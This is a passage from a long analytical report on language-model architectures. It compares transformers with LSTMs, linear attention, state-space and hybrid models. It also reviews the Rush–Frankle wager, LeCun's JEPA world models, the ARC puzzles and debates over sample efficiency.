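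The original version of the study gave an even larger total, over 20,000 at 10^23 operations. A newsletter from the research group Epoch AI gave the result considerable weight but objected to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, because the slopes might change at larger scales.

The LSTM may have had disadvantages besides the lack of tuning. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a single layer, which did better than two in their tests, but two might be better in a much larger model. They also limited its training signal to 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could relate any two tokens in a 128-token text. On the other hand, 128 tokens is short, and Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers pull ahead later in a text, so longer texts might have widened the gap.

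More recent recurrent networks have done much better. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained them in parallel. Their method treats the memory at every position as an unknown in one large system of equations, guesses all the values at once and then corrects them together. To make this practical, the team simplified the LSTM so that each value in its memory updates independently of the others. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times as fast as working step by step. A simplified LSTM with about 7 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer of similar size.

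*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that also trains in parallel. Across 672 training runs, with compute budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 operations, xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute. The team includes Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, and some of its members work for a company that develops xLSTM, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, the compute budgets were far larger than those in the Gundlach study.

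The shallow slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured therefore applies to the older LSTM, not to recurrent networks in general. Both newer networks also keep much of the transformer's layout and mainly replace its attention layers, so some of the transformer's advantage probably came from the rest of its design.

### What a small test would have shown

A team comparing the transformer with the LSTM on a very small compute budget in 2017 could easily have missed the transformer's advantage. If the fitted curves hold below 10^16 operations, the gain is about 4 at 10^15 and 2 at 10^14, and the LSTM is ahead below about 10^13. A gain of 2 is no larger than many routine improvements. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.87 just from moving the normalisation step within each layer.

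Testing on short passages could also have hidden the transformer's advantage, since Kaplan and colleagues found no difference between it and the LSTM on early tokens. A team could also have tuned the familiar LSTM better than the new transformer. Melis and colleagues suspected the reverse with the highway network, that researchers had tuned the new design better than the familiar one.

If poor tuning had raised the transformer's excess loss by 13% at every budget, it would have looked no better than the LSTM at 10^15 operations, and a team limited to that budget would have had little reason to continue. At 10^20 operations, the same badly tuned transformer would still have had a gain of about 25. Vaswani and colleagues trained even their base model with 3.3 × 10^18 operations, which took twelve hours on eight GPUs. That was enough compute to make the advantage obvious on English–German translation.

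## Proposed replacements for the transformer

Researchers have been looking for a design that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet that there was one to find, "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took the remark as a sign that industry leaders were losing faith in scaling. The remark doesn't have to mean that, since the transformer was itself a large gain and made scaling more effective.

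Altman predicted an architecture that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, but he gave no date. The transformer's gain was roughly 26-fold at 10^18 operations, and none of the leading candidates has shown a comparable gain over current transformers. Most have the narrower aim of reducing the computation needed to process long texts.

### Why long texts are expensive

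Attention compares each token with all the tokens before it, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons every time the model applies attention. That is 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. This hardly matters for short texts, because most of the computation is in the rest of the network, where it grows only in proportion to n.

Memory is often the tighter limit. While generating text, a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, each of the 32 layers stores 1,024 numbers for a token's keys and 1,024 for its values, at two bytes each. This comes to about 131 kilobytes per token, or 131 gigabytes for a million tokens, which is more than the 80 gigabytes an H100 GPU holds.

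Soon after the transformer was introduced in 2017, people began trying to keep its computation from growing with the square of the input length. The essayist Gwern, who keeps a catalogue of dozens of these attempts, concluded in mid-2023 that none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches.

### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention removes the growing store by leaving out the softmax. The output for token t is then a plain sum over the earlier tokens, and the multiplications can be regrouped:

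output(t) = Σ (q(t) · k(i)) v(i) = q(t) S(t), where S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t)ᵀ v(t)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, written as rows of numbers, and S is a square table that holds everything the model keeps about the text so far. Each new token updates the table but doesn't enlarge it. With keys and values of 128 numbers, reading the table takes about 16,000 (128²) multiplications. Ordinary attention needs about 128 million multiplications to compare the millionth token's query with all the earlier keys.

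State-space models reach a similar result from a different starting point, the mathematics of systems that change over time. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023. In simplified form, its memory h follows the rule

h(t) = a(t) · h(t−1) + b(t) · x(t)

where x is the new input, a sets how much of the old memory to keep and b sets how much of the input to add. This looks like the LSTM's rule, but Mamba computes a and b from the current input alone, so a GPU can train it on a whole text in parallel.

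A model with a fixed-size memory can't always recall exactly what it stored. Suppose each key is two numbers and each value is one. A linear-attention model stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), so its memory is the table (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. Then it stores 9 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8). The table becomes (10.4, 14.2), and the same query now returns 10.4. Ordinary attention stores the three entries separately, so with a sharp enough softmax it returns almost exactly 5. Newer versions of linear attention reduce the error by checking what the table already returns for a key and writing only a correction, but a fixed-size table can still keep only a limited number of entries separate.

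Researchers often test for this weakness with a phonebook, a list of names and numbers followed by a request for one person's number. A transformer can go back to the right line, but a model with a fixed memory has to store the number before the request shows which one is needed. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes phonebook tests on two pure Mamba-2 models, using 150 entries for Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model and 400 for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter one. Even the longer list is only several thousand tokens, far less than a coding agent handles in an ordinary session.

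### How often published improvements hold up

Most proposals are less radical than Mamba and change one part of the transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues tested more than 40 of them at Google. They rebuilt each one in the same code, trained it on about 34 billion tokens with the same settings, and compared it with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, trying to match either the number of parameters or operations.

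Most of the changes did not meaningfully help. The successful ones were mainly small adjustments, such as a different activation function, or changes that added parameters or made the model slower. Several came from people working in the same codebase. The standard transformer finished with a loss of 1.838. The SwiGLU activation function lowered it to 1.789, and the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, lowered it to 1.758. The Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly, had a higher loss of 2.053 despite using almost four times as many operations as the standard transformer.

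Narang and colleagues can be criticized for not tuning each design, but they did try 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and even the best had a higher loss than the standard model after the same number of training steps. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

The study is less fair to designs meant to save compute. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network, had a worse loss than the baseline, at 1.918, but used about a sixth of the operations. A measure of compute-equivalent gain would have included that saving. On the hardware used, though, the model ran only 23% faster.

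Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 modifications (the paper's count of 20 includes the baseline) at 1.2 billion parameters, measuring accuracy on 12 tasks as well as loss. They also trained the baseline three times to see how much scores vary by luck. The repeated runs matter because 19 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of looking good or bad by luck, would produce at least one false result 62% of the time.

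After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two modifications were better than the baseline, five were worse and the other 12 showed no clear difference. The best gained 0.9 percentage points. One of the two better modifications failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other still beat the baseline at that size but fell from first place to sixth. The seven promising designs that finished training at the larger size all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, although part of that margin could come from an unusually low baseline score, because the team trained the baseline only once at that size.

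Their results also show a weakness in judging designs by loss. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy by 16 points, so a compute-equivalent gain calculated from loss would have reflected little of the drop in accuracy.

Both studies set a strict test for new ideas. Zhao and colleagues used one training recipe throughout and concede that some of the designs that failed might work with another recipe or in much larger models. The inventors of two of the designs that did badly had reported gains in very large mixture-of-experts models.

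*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including the standard transformer, the Switch Transformer and Performer, which uses a form of linear attention. It found that the best design could change as the models grew. A small test is therefore a poor way to choose among good designs, though it is still useful for discarding bad ones.

### Nvidia's comparison of Mamba and transformers

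In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Nvidia researchers trained a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid of the two on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Each model had about 8 billion parameters and took roughly 1.7 × 10^23 operations to train. Attention made up about 7% of the hybrid's layers.

Pure Mamba-2 matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying or looking up information from the prompt, including the phonebook test. The hybrid, which added a few attention layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. Those layers apparently restored most of the missing recall.

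On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, the hybrid trailed the transformer early in training. It caught up after 1.5 trillion tokens and then pulled clearly ahead, so a test stopped after 1 trillion tokens would have favored the transformer.

Other researchers have since found much the same. *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), from the non-profit institute Ai2, compares the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with its Olmo Hybrid and reports that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. There is now a fairly strong case for hybrids, but only a weak one for removing attention altogether.

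### What the laboratories adopted

Chinese companies that publish their models' designs have moved furthest from the standard transformer. Many of their models combine linear attention with sparse attention, which keeps the whole text available but uses only part of it at each step. DeepSeek's 2025 version of sparse attention uses a small network to score all earlier tokens, then applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 with the highest scores. The computation needed for scoring still grows with the square of the text's length, but it is much less than full attention would need.

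| Model | Released | Layers that pass information between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 7 linear for each full-attention layer |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 3 linear for each full-attention layer |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 3 linear for each full-attention layer |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | Full attention |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | Sparse attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 3 linear for each sparse layer |
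| GLM-5.3-Flash | By September 2026 | 34 linear and 11 sparse |

MiniMax's changes of direction are the most informative. Li Na (2026) reports in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, that the company decided in late 2023 to build its next main model on linear attention. The project would take more than 80% of the company's research and development resources. Yiran Zhong, who led the design, thought the chance of success was close to 99%. He guessed that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, would have put it at about 50%.

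MiniMax's 15-billion-parameter model with only linear attention performed almost as well as a transformer. Larger versions had trouble finding particular details in long texts, so the company put back one full-attention layer for every seven linear ones. It ran about 3,700 training experiments before committing to MiniMax-01, which has 456 billion parameters.

As MiniMax scaled up further, its hybrid-attention model fell behind on problems that require several linked steps of reasoning. The team found a fix in small experiments, but the benchmarks it had used for MiniMax-01 had not revealed the problem, and it could not know what other weaknesses they had failed to detect. For M2, the team went back to full attention, which required more compute but was more predictable.

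AI agents then made efficiency on long texts more important, because an agent's searches, code and error messages accumulate over dozens of steps and the model has to process the growing record at each one. Li reports that MiniMax says its M3 model needs about a twentieth as much compute per token as its predecessor when the text is a million tokens long.

Companies now freely borrow these components from each other. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses a method from Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, in its linear layers, and its sparse layers follow DeepSeek's. Nvidia has also acted on its 2024 result with its Nemotron 3 models, which mix Mamba-2 with attention. The largest one listed in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* has 550 billion parameters.

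### Cheaper to run or more capable

If only one layer in four of a hybrid keeps keys and values for the whole text, the memory needed for them shrinks by about 75%, from 131 gigabytes to 33 in the Llama example. The quadratic part of the computation also falls to a quarter, but it still grows with the square of the text's length. A hybrid with some full attention therefore delays the problem of long texts, and replacing the remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones delays it further.

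Gains in capability are much smaller. In a matched comparison in Moonshot's technical report on Kimi Linear, the hybrid did better than full attention, used up to 75% less memory for keys and values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. In the report's scaling experiments, its compute-equivalent gain in training was about 1.16-fold. That is useful, but it equals less than two months of growth in training compute at 4.1-fold a year and is far smaller than the gain Altman described.

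Announcements often combine savings from several sources. Alibaba reported that Qwen3-Next beat its older Qwen3-32B with less than a tenth of the training compute. But Qwen3-Next is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, while the older model uses all 32 billion. That difference alone could account for most of the saving.

A model that costs less to run can still lead to better results, because a company can spend the savings on longer reasoning or let an agent keep more of its earlier work in context. The American start-up Subquadratic is betting on this. *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the company's Savant model, released on 2 December 2026, uses sparse attention to accept 4 million tokens, compared with 1 million for the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Alex Whedon, says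 customers do better when they supply much more of their data, although they typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when a model accepts a million.

Savant's window size is weak evidence of its abilities. Dotson notes that existing models become inaccurate well before their windows are full, and sparse attention adds the risk of skipping a passage that matters. A fair test would give Savant and a leading transformer the same long documents and questions, then compare accuracy and cost. Subquadratic offered a 12-million-token model in May 2026, but started Savant at 4 million so that customers could get used to it.

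The strongest models are closed, so much less is known about them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their architectures. Google has described earlier Gemini models as mixture-of-experts transformers, without saying exactly how their attention works. Any of these companies may already use linear or sparse layers, or may have tried them and given up. Prices and context lengths are poor evidence of which layers a model uses, because better chips and software can also make long texts cheaper to process.

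### The Rush–Frankle wager

In 2022 two researchers made a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still hold "the state-of-the-art position" for "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet that one would, and Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet against it.

Rush explained his choice in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. He was impressed by S4, a state-space model that Gu had helped develop and a forerunner of Mamba. He also wanted to believe that someone in a lab with a small budget could still come up with something radically new. But he said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He expected companies to avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed, because training a very large model takes years of planning. He also expected chipmakers to build hardware for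 transformers, which would make alternatives harder to explore.

MiniMax's experience fits this account well. Few companies would spend most of their research budget on a design that the founder might give even odds of success, and MiniMax backed away from its alternative design when it could not rule out hidden weaknesses.

Two forecasting sites have published probabilities for the outcome. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* uses the wager's wording, and its users bet with play money. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024) is nearly the same question, with the same deadline.

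| Date | Site | Probability that transformers still lead |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% |
| Between February and September 2025 | Metaculus | 90% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% |
| October or November 2025 | Metaculus | 98% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% |

The gap between the sites is too large to reflect different views of the technology. The Metaculus question covers "transformer models", which is if anything narrower than "Transformer-like", yet its forecasters were more confident. Both groups are small, with 19 forecasters on Metaculus and 129 traders on Manifold. Some Manifold traders may also have been betting on how someone would interpret the terms.

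Those terms are the main difficulty. One trader reported that Rush, when asked about mixture-of-experts models, said they count as transformers if their experts do. Hybrids are harder to classify, and other Manifold questions define transformers differently. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing of information between tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash easily qualifies, since all of its 45 layers use some form of attention. Nvidia's hybrids do not qualify unless Mamba-2 counts as linear attention, and Mamba-2's inventors have shown that the two are mathematically very close.

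Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* counts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as a new architecture. Under that rule, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear might both count in Rush's favor. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* has a tie-break that favors the transformer if the result is too close to call. The wager's proposition has neither a definition nor a tie-break.

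Even so, Frankle will almost certainly win. "Transformer-like" is a loose term that most readers would apply to a model with attention layers, and the hybrids have those and also keep the transformer's overall layout. For Rush to win, the best models on most language benchmarks would have to use something clearly different. Nobody has shown that they do, although there is a small chance that closed models do so in secret. As of early December 2026, a reasonable estimate of Frankle's chance of winning is about 97%.

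The state-space models that inspired Rush's prediction have fared better than the prediction itself. They have not displaced the transformer, but their descendants now perform much of the computation in some large models. No rival to attention had achieved that much when he made the bet.

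## World models, small recursive models and other open claims

Linear and sparse attention make a language model cheaper to run, but the model still learns by predicting the next token. Yann LeCun thinks this kind of training cannot lead to human-level intelligence, however large the network. François Chollet has argued that language models cannot adapt to problems unlike those in their training data. Several new companies are developing systems that learn differently. Some of these forecasts have already failed, but most have deadlines in 2027 or later.

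### LeCun's case against predicting text

LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to roughly 10^15 bytes, about 50 times the text used to train a large language model at the time.

He also thinks that writing one token at a time is unreliable. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

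P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, the chance that an answer has no errors is 37% at 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 at 10,000. LeCun said in 2023 that this could not be fixed without a major redesign. But the calculation assumes that a model never corrects a mistake, and models that reason at length now routinely correct theirs.

LeCun wants to build a world model instead. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he defines this as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Video is the obvious training data, but he doesn't want the model to predict pixels. Nobody can say where each leaf on a tree will be in two seconds, so a model that has to predict this will waste computation on the leaves or produce a blurry prediction.

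### Predicting representations

His alternative, which he set out in a 2022 paper, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the video version, training works like this:

1. An encoder network sees a video with parts hidden and turns it into a representation, a set of numbers that describes the content.
2. A second encoder does the same for the complete video.
3. A predictor network uses the first representation to guess the second encoder's numbers for the hidden parts.
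4. Training reduces the distance between the guess and those numbers.

Because the error is a distance between representations, the encoders can omit the leaves. They could also produce the same numbers for every video, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. A common safeguard is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first.

To plan, the system needs a predictor that also takes actions as input. It encodes the current view as s and a picture of the goal as g, then looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

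distance(predict(s, a₁, …, a_T), g)

Suppose the goal is (3, 1), and the predictor predicts that one sequence of actions will end at (2, 1) and another at (1, 3). Adding the differences in each number gives distances of 1 and 4, so the first sequence is better. In practice, the system tries hundreds of random sequences, samples more around the best ones, carries out the first action and then observes the new state. A language model can also plan by writing out steps, but LeCun wants this search built into the system.

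### LeCun's predictions so far

| Date | Prediction | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | None | Failed |
| March 2023 | Errors make long answers diverge, and only a major redesign can fix it | None | Failed |
| January 2025 | Nobody "in their right mind" will use language models as the central component of an AI system | January 2030 | Open, with little sign of it |
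| March 2025 | There will be no "country of geniuses in a data center" within two years | March 2027 | Open |
| Autumn 2025 | World models will be the dominant AI architecture within three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Open |

Chatbots could answer the table question by early 2023. The first forecast to come due is about an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which LeCun called nonsense. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, says the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, though I know of no accepted proof. LeCun can fairly reply that a genius at mathematics is not a genius at everything, and that robots are still far behind people at physical work. He may be right about human-level AI in March 2027, but if the proof is real, he seems to have underestimated what language models could do by then.

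### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

The best published evidence for LeCun's programme comes from V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta released in June 2025. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on more than a million hours of video, then trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The system picked up and moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, in laboratories where it had not been trained. Octo, a robot model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%.

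V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for a rival that generated video. This supports LeCun's choice of what to predict, because the system could compare many more possible actions in the time available. But the rivals were trained on different data, so the comparison wasn't matched. People also had to supply pictures of the goal and of the steps along the way, and moving the camera could disrupt the system. On a new Meta test of whether events in a video were physically possible, V-JEPA 2 and other leading models did little better than chance, while people scored well above 80%.

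Later results have been encouraging but modest. Meta's VL-JEPA, from December 2025, predicts a representation of an answer instead of its words. In a comparison using the same vision encoder and training data, it outperformed a conventional model with twice as many trainable parameters. V-JEPA 2.1, from March 2026, raised a robot's grasping success rate by 20 percentage points.

LeCun had left Meta by then to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which has raised $1.03 billion. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that papers from his circle in May strengthened the theoretical case for JEPA but also found current models brittle. In July, LeCun was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In September, an AMI vice-president described the company as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products (ClawBeat,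 *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

LeCun and Randall Balestriero followed in October with a study in which a small model represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes the small model as "well fed", so its data may explain part of the result. The study doesn't show that a better representation would let the small model do what the larger one does, and nobody has yet shown that JEPA's advantage grows with compute.

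### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

Chollet's objection is about learning. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, high scores alone are weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can train a system to do well at any fixed task. He designed the ARC puzzles to be hard to master this way. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

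Chollet thought scaled language models would fail because they store a vast number of patterns and retrieve or blend them, whereas each ARC puzzle needs a small new program. The early results supported him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, after an enormous increase in scale. In June 2024 he called language models an "off-ramp" on the way to general AI and helped launch ARC Prize, a contest offering more than $1 million in prizes. Within days, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached 50% on the public puzzles by having GPT-4o write about 8,000 candidate programs per puzzle. That fitted Chollet's view that progress would come from combining neural networks with program search.

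In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark at about $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize later estimated that the larger run cost about $4,500 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on most of the public training puzzles, and the version it released the following April scored at most 53%. But a year after the December result, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 a puzzle.

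Chollet called o3 a breakthrough and suggested that it searched through chains of reasoning. He was right that larger pretraining runs alone had not been enough. But o3 was still a language model. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The gain came from this new training method and from more compute used for each answer, so the advance made scaling more productive.

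The same month, he predicted more precisely that o3 might score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored about 3%. Other language models later solved most of that test too.

| Version | Format | Early score | Best recent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | 0%, GPT-3 | 96%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Harder grid puzzles | About 3%, o3 | 91.25%, ARC Prize contest winner, December 2026 |
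| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games with no instructions | Below 1%, all leading models | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup; 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, provider's setup |

The two ARC-AGI-3 figures differ because of the software around the model. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The provider's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% without these aids. OpenAI describes the same effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

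Nvidia (2026) reports an even larger jump, from 30% to 100%, after putting Claude Opus 5 inside its own agent software. That result is weaker evidence than a score on hidden games, because it came from public games that anyone can study. The design of the software around the model still clearly matters, but every system in these comparisons depended on a large language model.

The contest limits computing power to reward ideas, but the leaders still found a way to use scale. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The entry fit Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Alibaba's hybrid-attention model, onto four modest GPUs by removing some of the model's experts and storing the rest at three bits per weight. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

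### Two small recursive models

In 2025 two very small networks did surprisingly well on the ARC puzzles, and their supporters took this as evidence against scale. Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence built the first, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM. It has 27 million parameters and two connected networks, which the team compared to fast and slow processes in the brain:

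1. The fast network updates its working state several times, using the puzzle and the slow network's state.
2. The slow network updates once, using the fast network's result, and the cycle repeats.
3. The model produces a complete answer.
4. An outer loop passes both states back in and starts again, up to 16 times. During training, each pass ends with a correction towards the right answer.

HRM reported 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize measured 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, then ran an ablation in August 2025 to find out which parts of the model were responsible for its performance. Replacing the two-level design with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score by only about 5 points. The outer loop mattered much more. Adding one extra pass raised the score by 13 points, and running eight passes instead of one roughly doubled the score.

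The training data mattered just as much, and the advertised hierarchy was one of the least important parts of HRM. The model identifies each puzzle by a learned label, so it can only attempt puzzles whose worked examples were in its training data. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the test puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. Training on other puzzles therefore helped little. Rotated and recoloured copies of each puzzle were also essential, though 300 copies worked nearly as well as the 1,000 in the original.

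Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung reached a similar conclusion by simplifying the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model, from October 2025, has 7 million parameters in a single two-layer network. It keeps the puzzle x, a current answer y and a scratchpad z:

1. It updates z six times from x, y and the old z.
2. It updates y once from y and z.
3. It does steps 1 and 2 three times, and training backpropagates through the whole of the third round.
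4. The outer loop repeats all this up to 16 times, starting from the latest y and z.

The model reuses its few parameters many times, so a full run passes through 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers, while a large language model typically has about a hundred.

The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. ARC Prize's tests gave 40% and 6%. The model solved 87.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55% for HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Sudoku ablations were again evidence against hierarchy, since splitting the network in two lowered the score to 82.4%. Backpropagating through only the last updates, as HRM does, lowered it to 56.5%. Doubling the number of layers also lowered the score, probably because the training set had only 1,000 puzzles.

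She called it "a trap" to think that hard tasks require enormous models that cost millions to train. This is close to a substitution claim, and it holds for some puzzles with fixed formats. But her model has to train on each new ARC puzzle's examples, and it can't hold a conversation or write a program. When researchers gave the trained model a blank puzzle label, its accuracy fell to zero. Recursion has also done poorly in language, as the Universal Transformer's results showed.

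Small models have improved since. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. That would have beaten the previous year's winning score of 24.03%, but it is far below this year's 91.25%. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a program search that uses no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each.

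### Learning from few examples

Patel (2026) makes the broadest argument for a new method in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay published in June. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. He adds that companies still pay hundreds of experts to write examples of each new skill, whereas an educated person needs only a little instruction.

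Patel also gives a reason why larger networks can't close the gap. The Chinchilla study fitted the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. Its fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, the parameter term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. The excess loss is then 1.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold with no change in loss. This would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

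If the curve holds, a gap of at least several thousand-fold remains. This is a strong argument against the popular explanation that people learn quickly because the brain has more connections than any model has parameters. It has less bearing on other ways of training a large network. For example, Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that very large networks might learn as efficiently as people under a different training regime.

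The essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), published on the forum LessWrong shortly before Patel's, gives the opposing case. Its author thinks most comparisons are unfair because they set an educated person against an untrained network. In a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in less than two minutes. They took more than 20 minutes when the team disguised the objects so that they couldn't recognise ladders, keys or enemies.

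The author also points to EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of a game and plans inside it. After two hours of play per game, its average score across a set of Atari games was above the human baseline, but it did badly on games that need long exploration. Companies have not yet trained language models this way on a large scale. The author therefore accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but expects them to look familiar and to need more compute per example.

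Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that no known algorithm could have 18 years of varied experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He also pointed out that people who are blind and deaf are about as intelligent as anyone else, despite receiving far less sensory data. This also weakens LeCun's argument, which relies on how much a child sees. Byrnes goes much further than Patel and guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level AI. He gives no date for this pure substitution claim.

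Charlie O'Neill replied to Patel that the gap is real but measures "the wrong loop". Pretraining is extremely wasteful, but a developer does it once, and the resulting model may then adapt quickly. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in games it had not seen before. It did this by writing down the rules in its own shorthand and using them to plan.

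These games are short and have simple rules, so they don't settle whether a model could learn a profession from a few weeks of practice. But Patel's evidence about professional skills is mainly job advertisements from companies that sell training data. Nobody seems to have measured how many examples a trained model and a trained person need to learn the same new job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a November interview, Patel still said that weak learning makes models less productive at work. By then he expected AI researchers to overcome such limits quickly, even if the researchers were AI systems that learn inefficiently.

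### Other bets made in 2026

Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, thought in 2024 that general AI might arrive in 2025. He has since founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with them, explains their plan to build a model that keeps learning after release.

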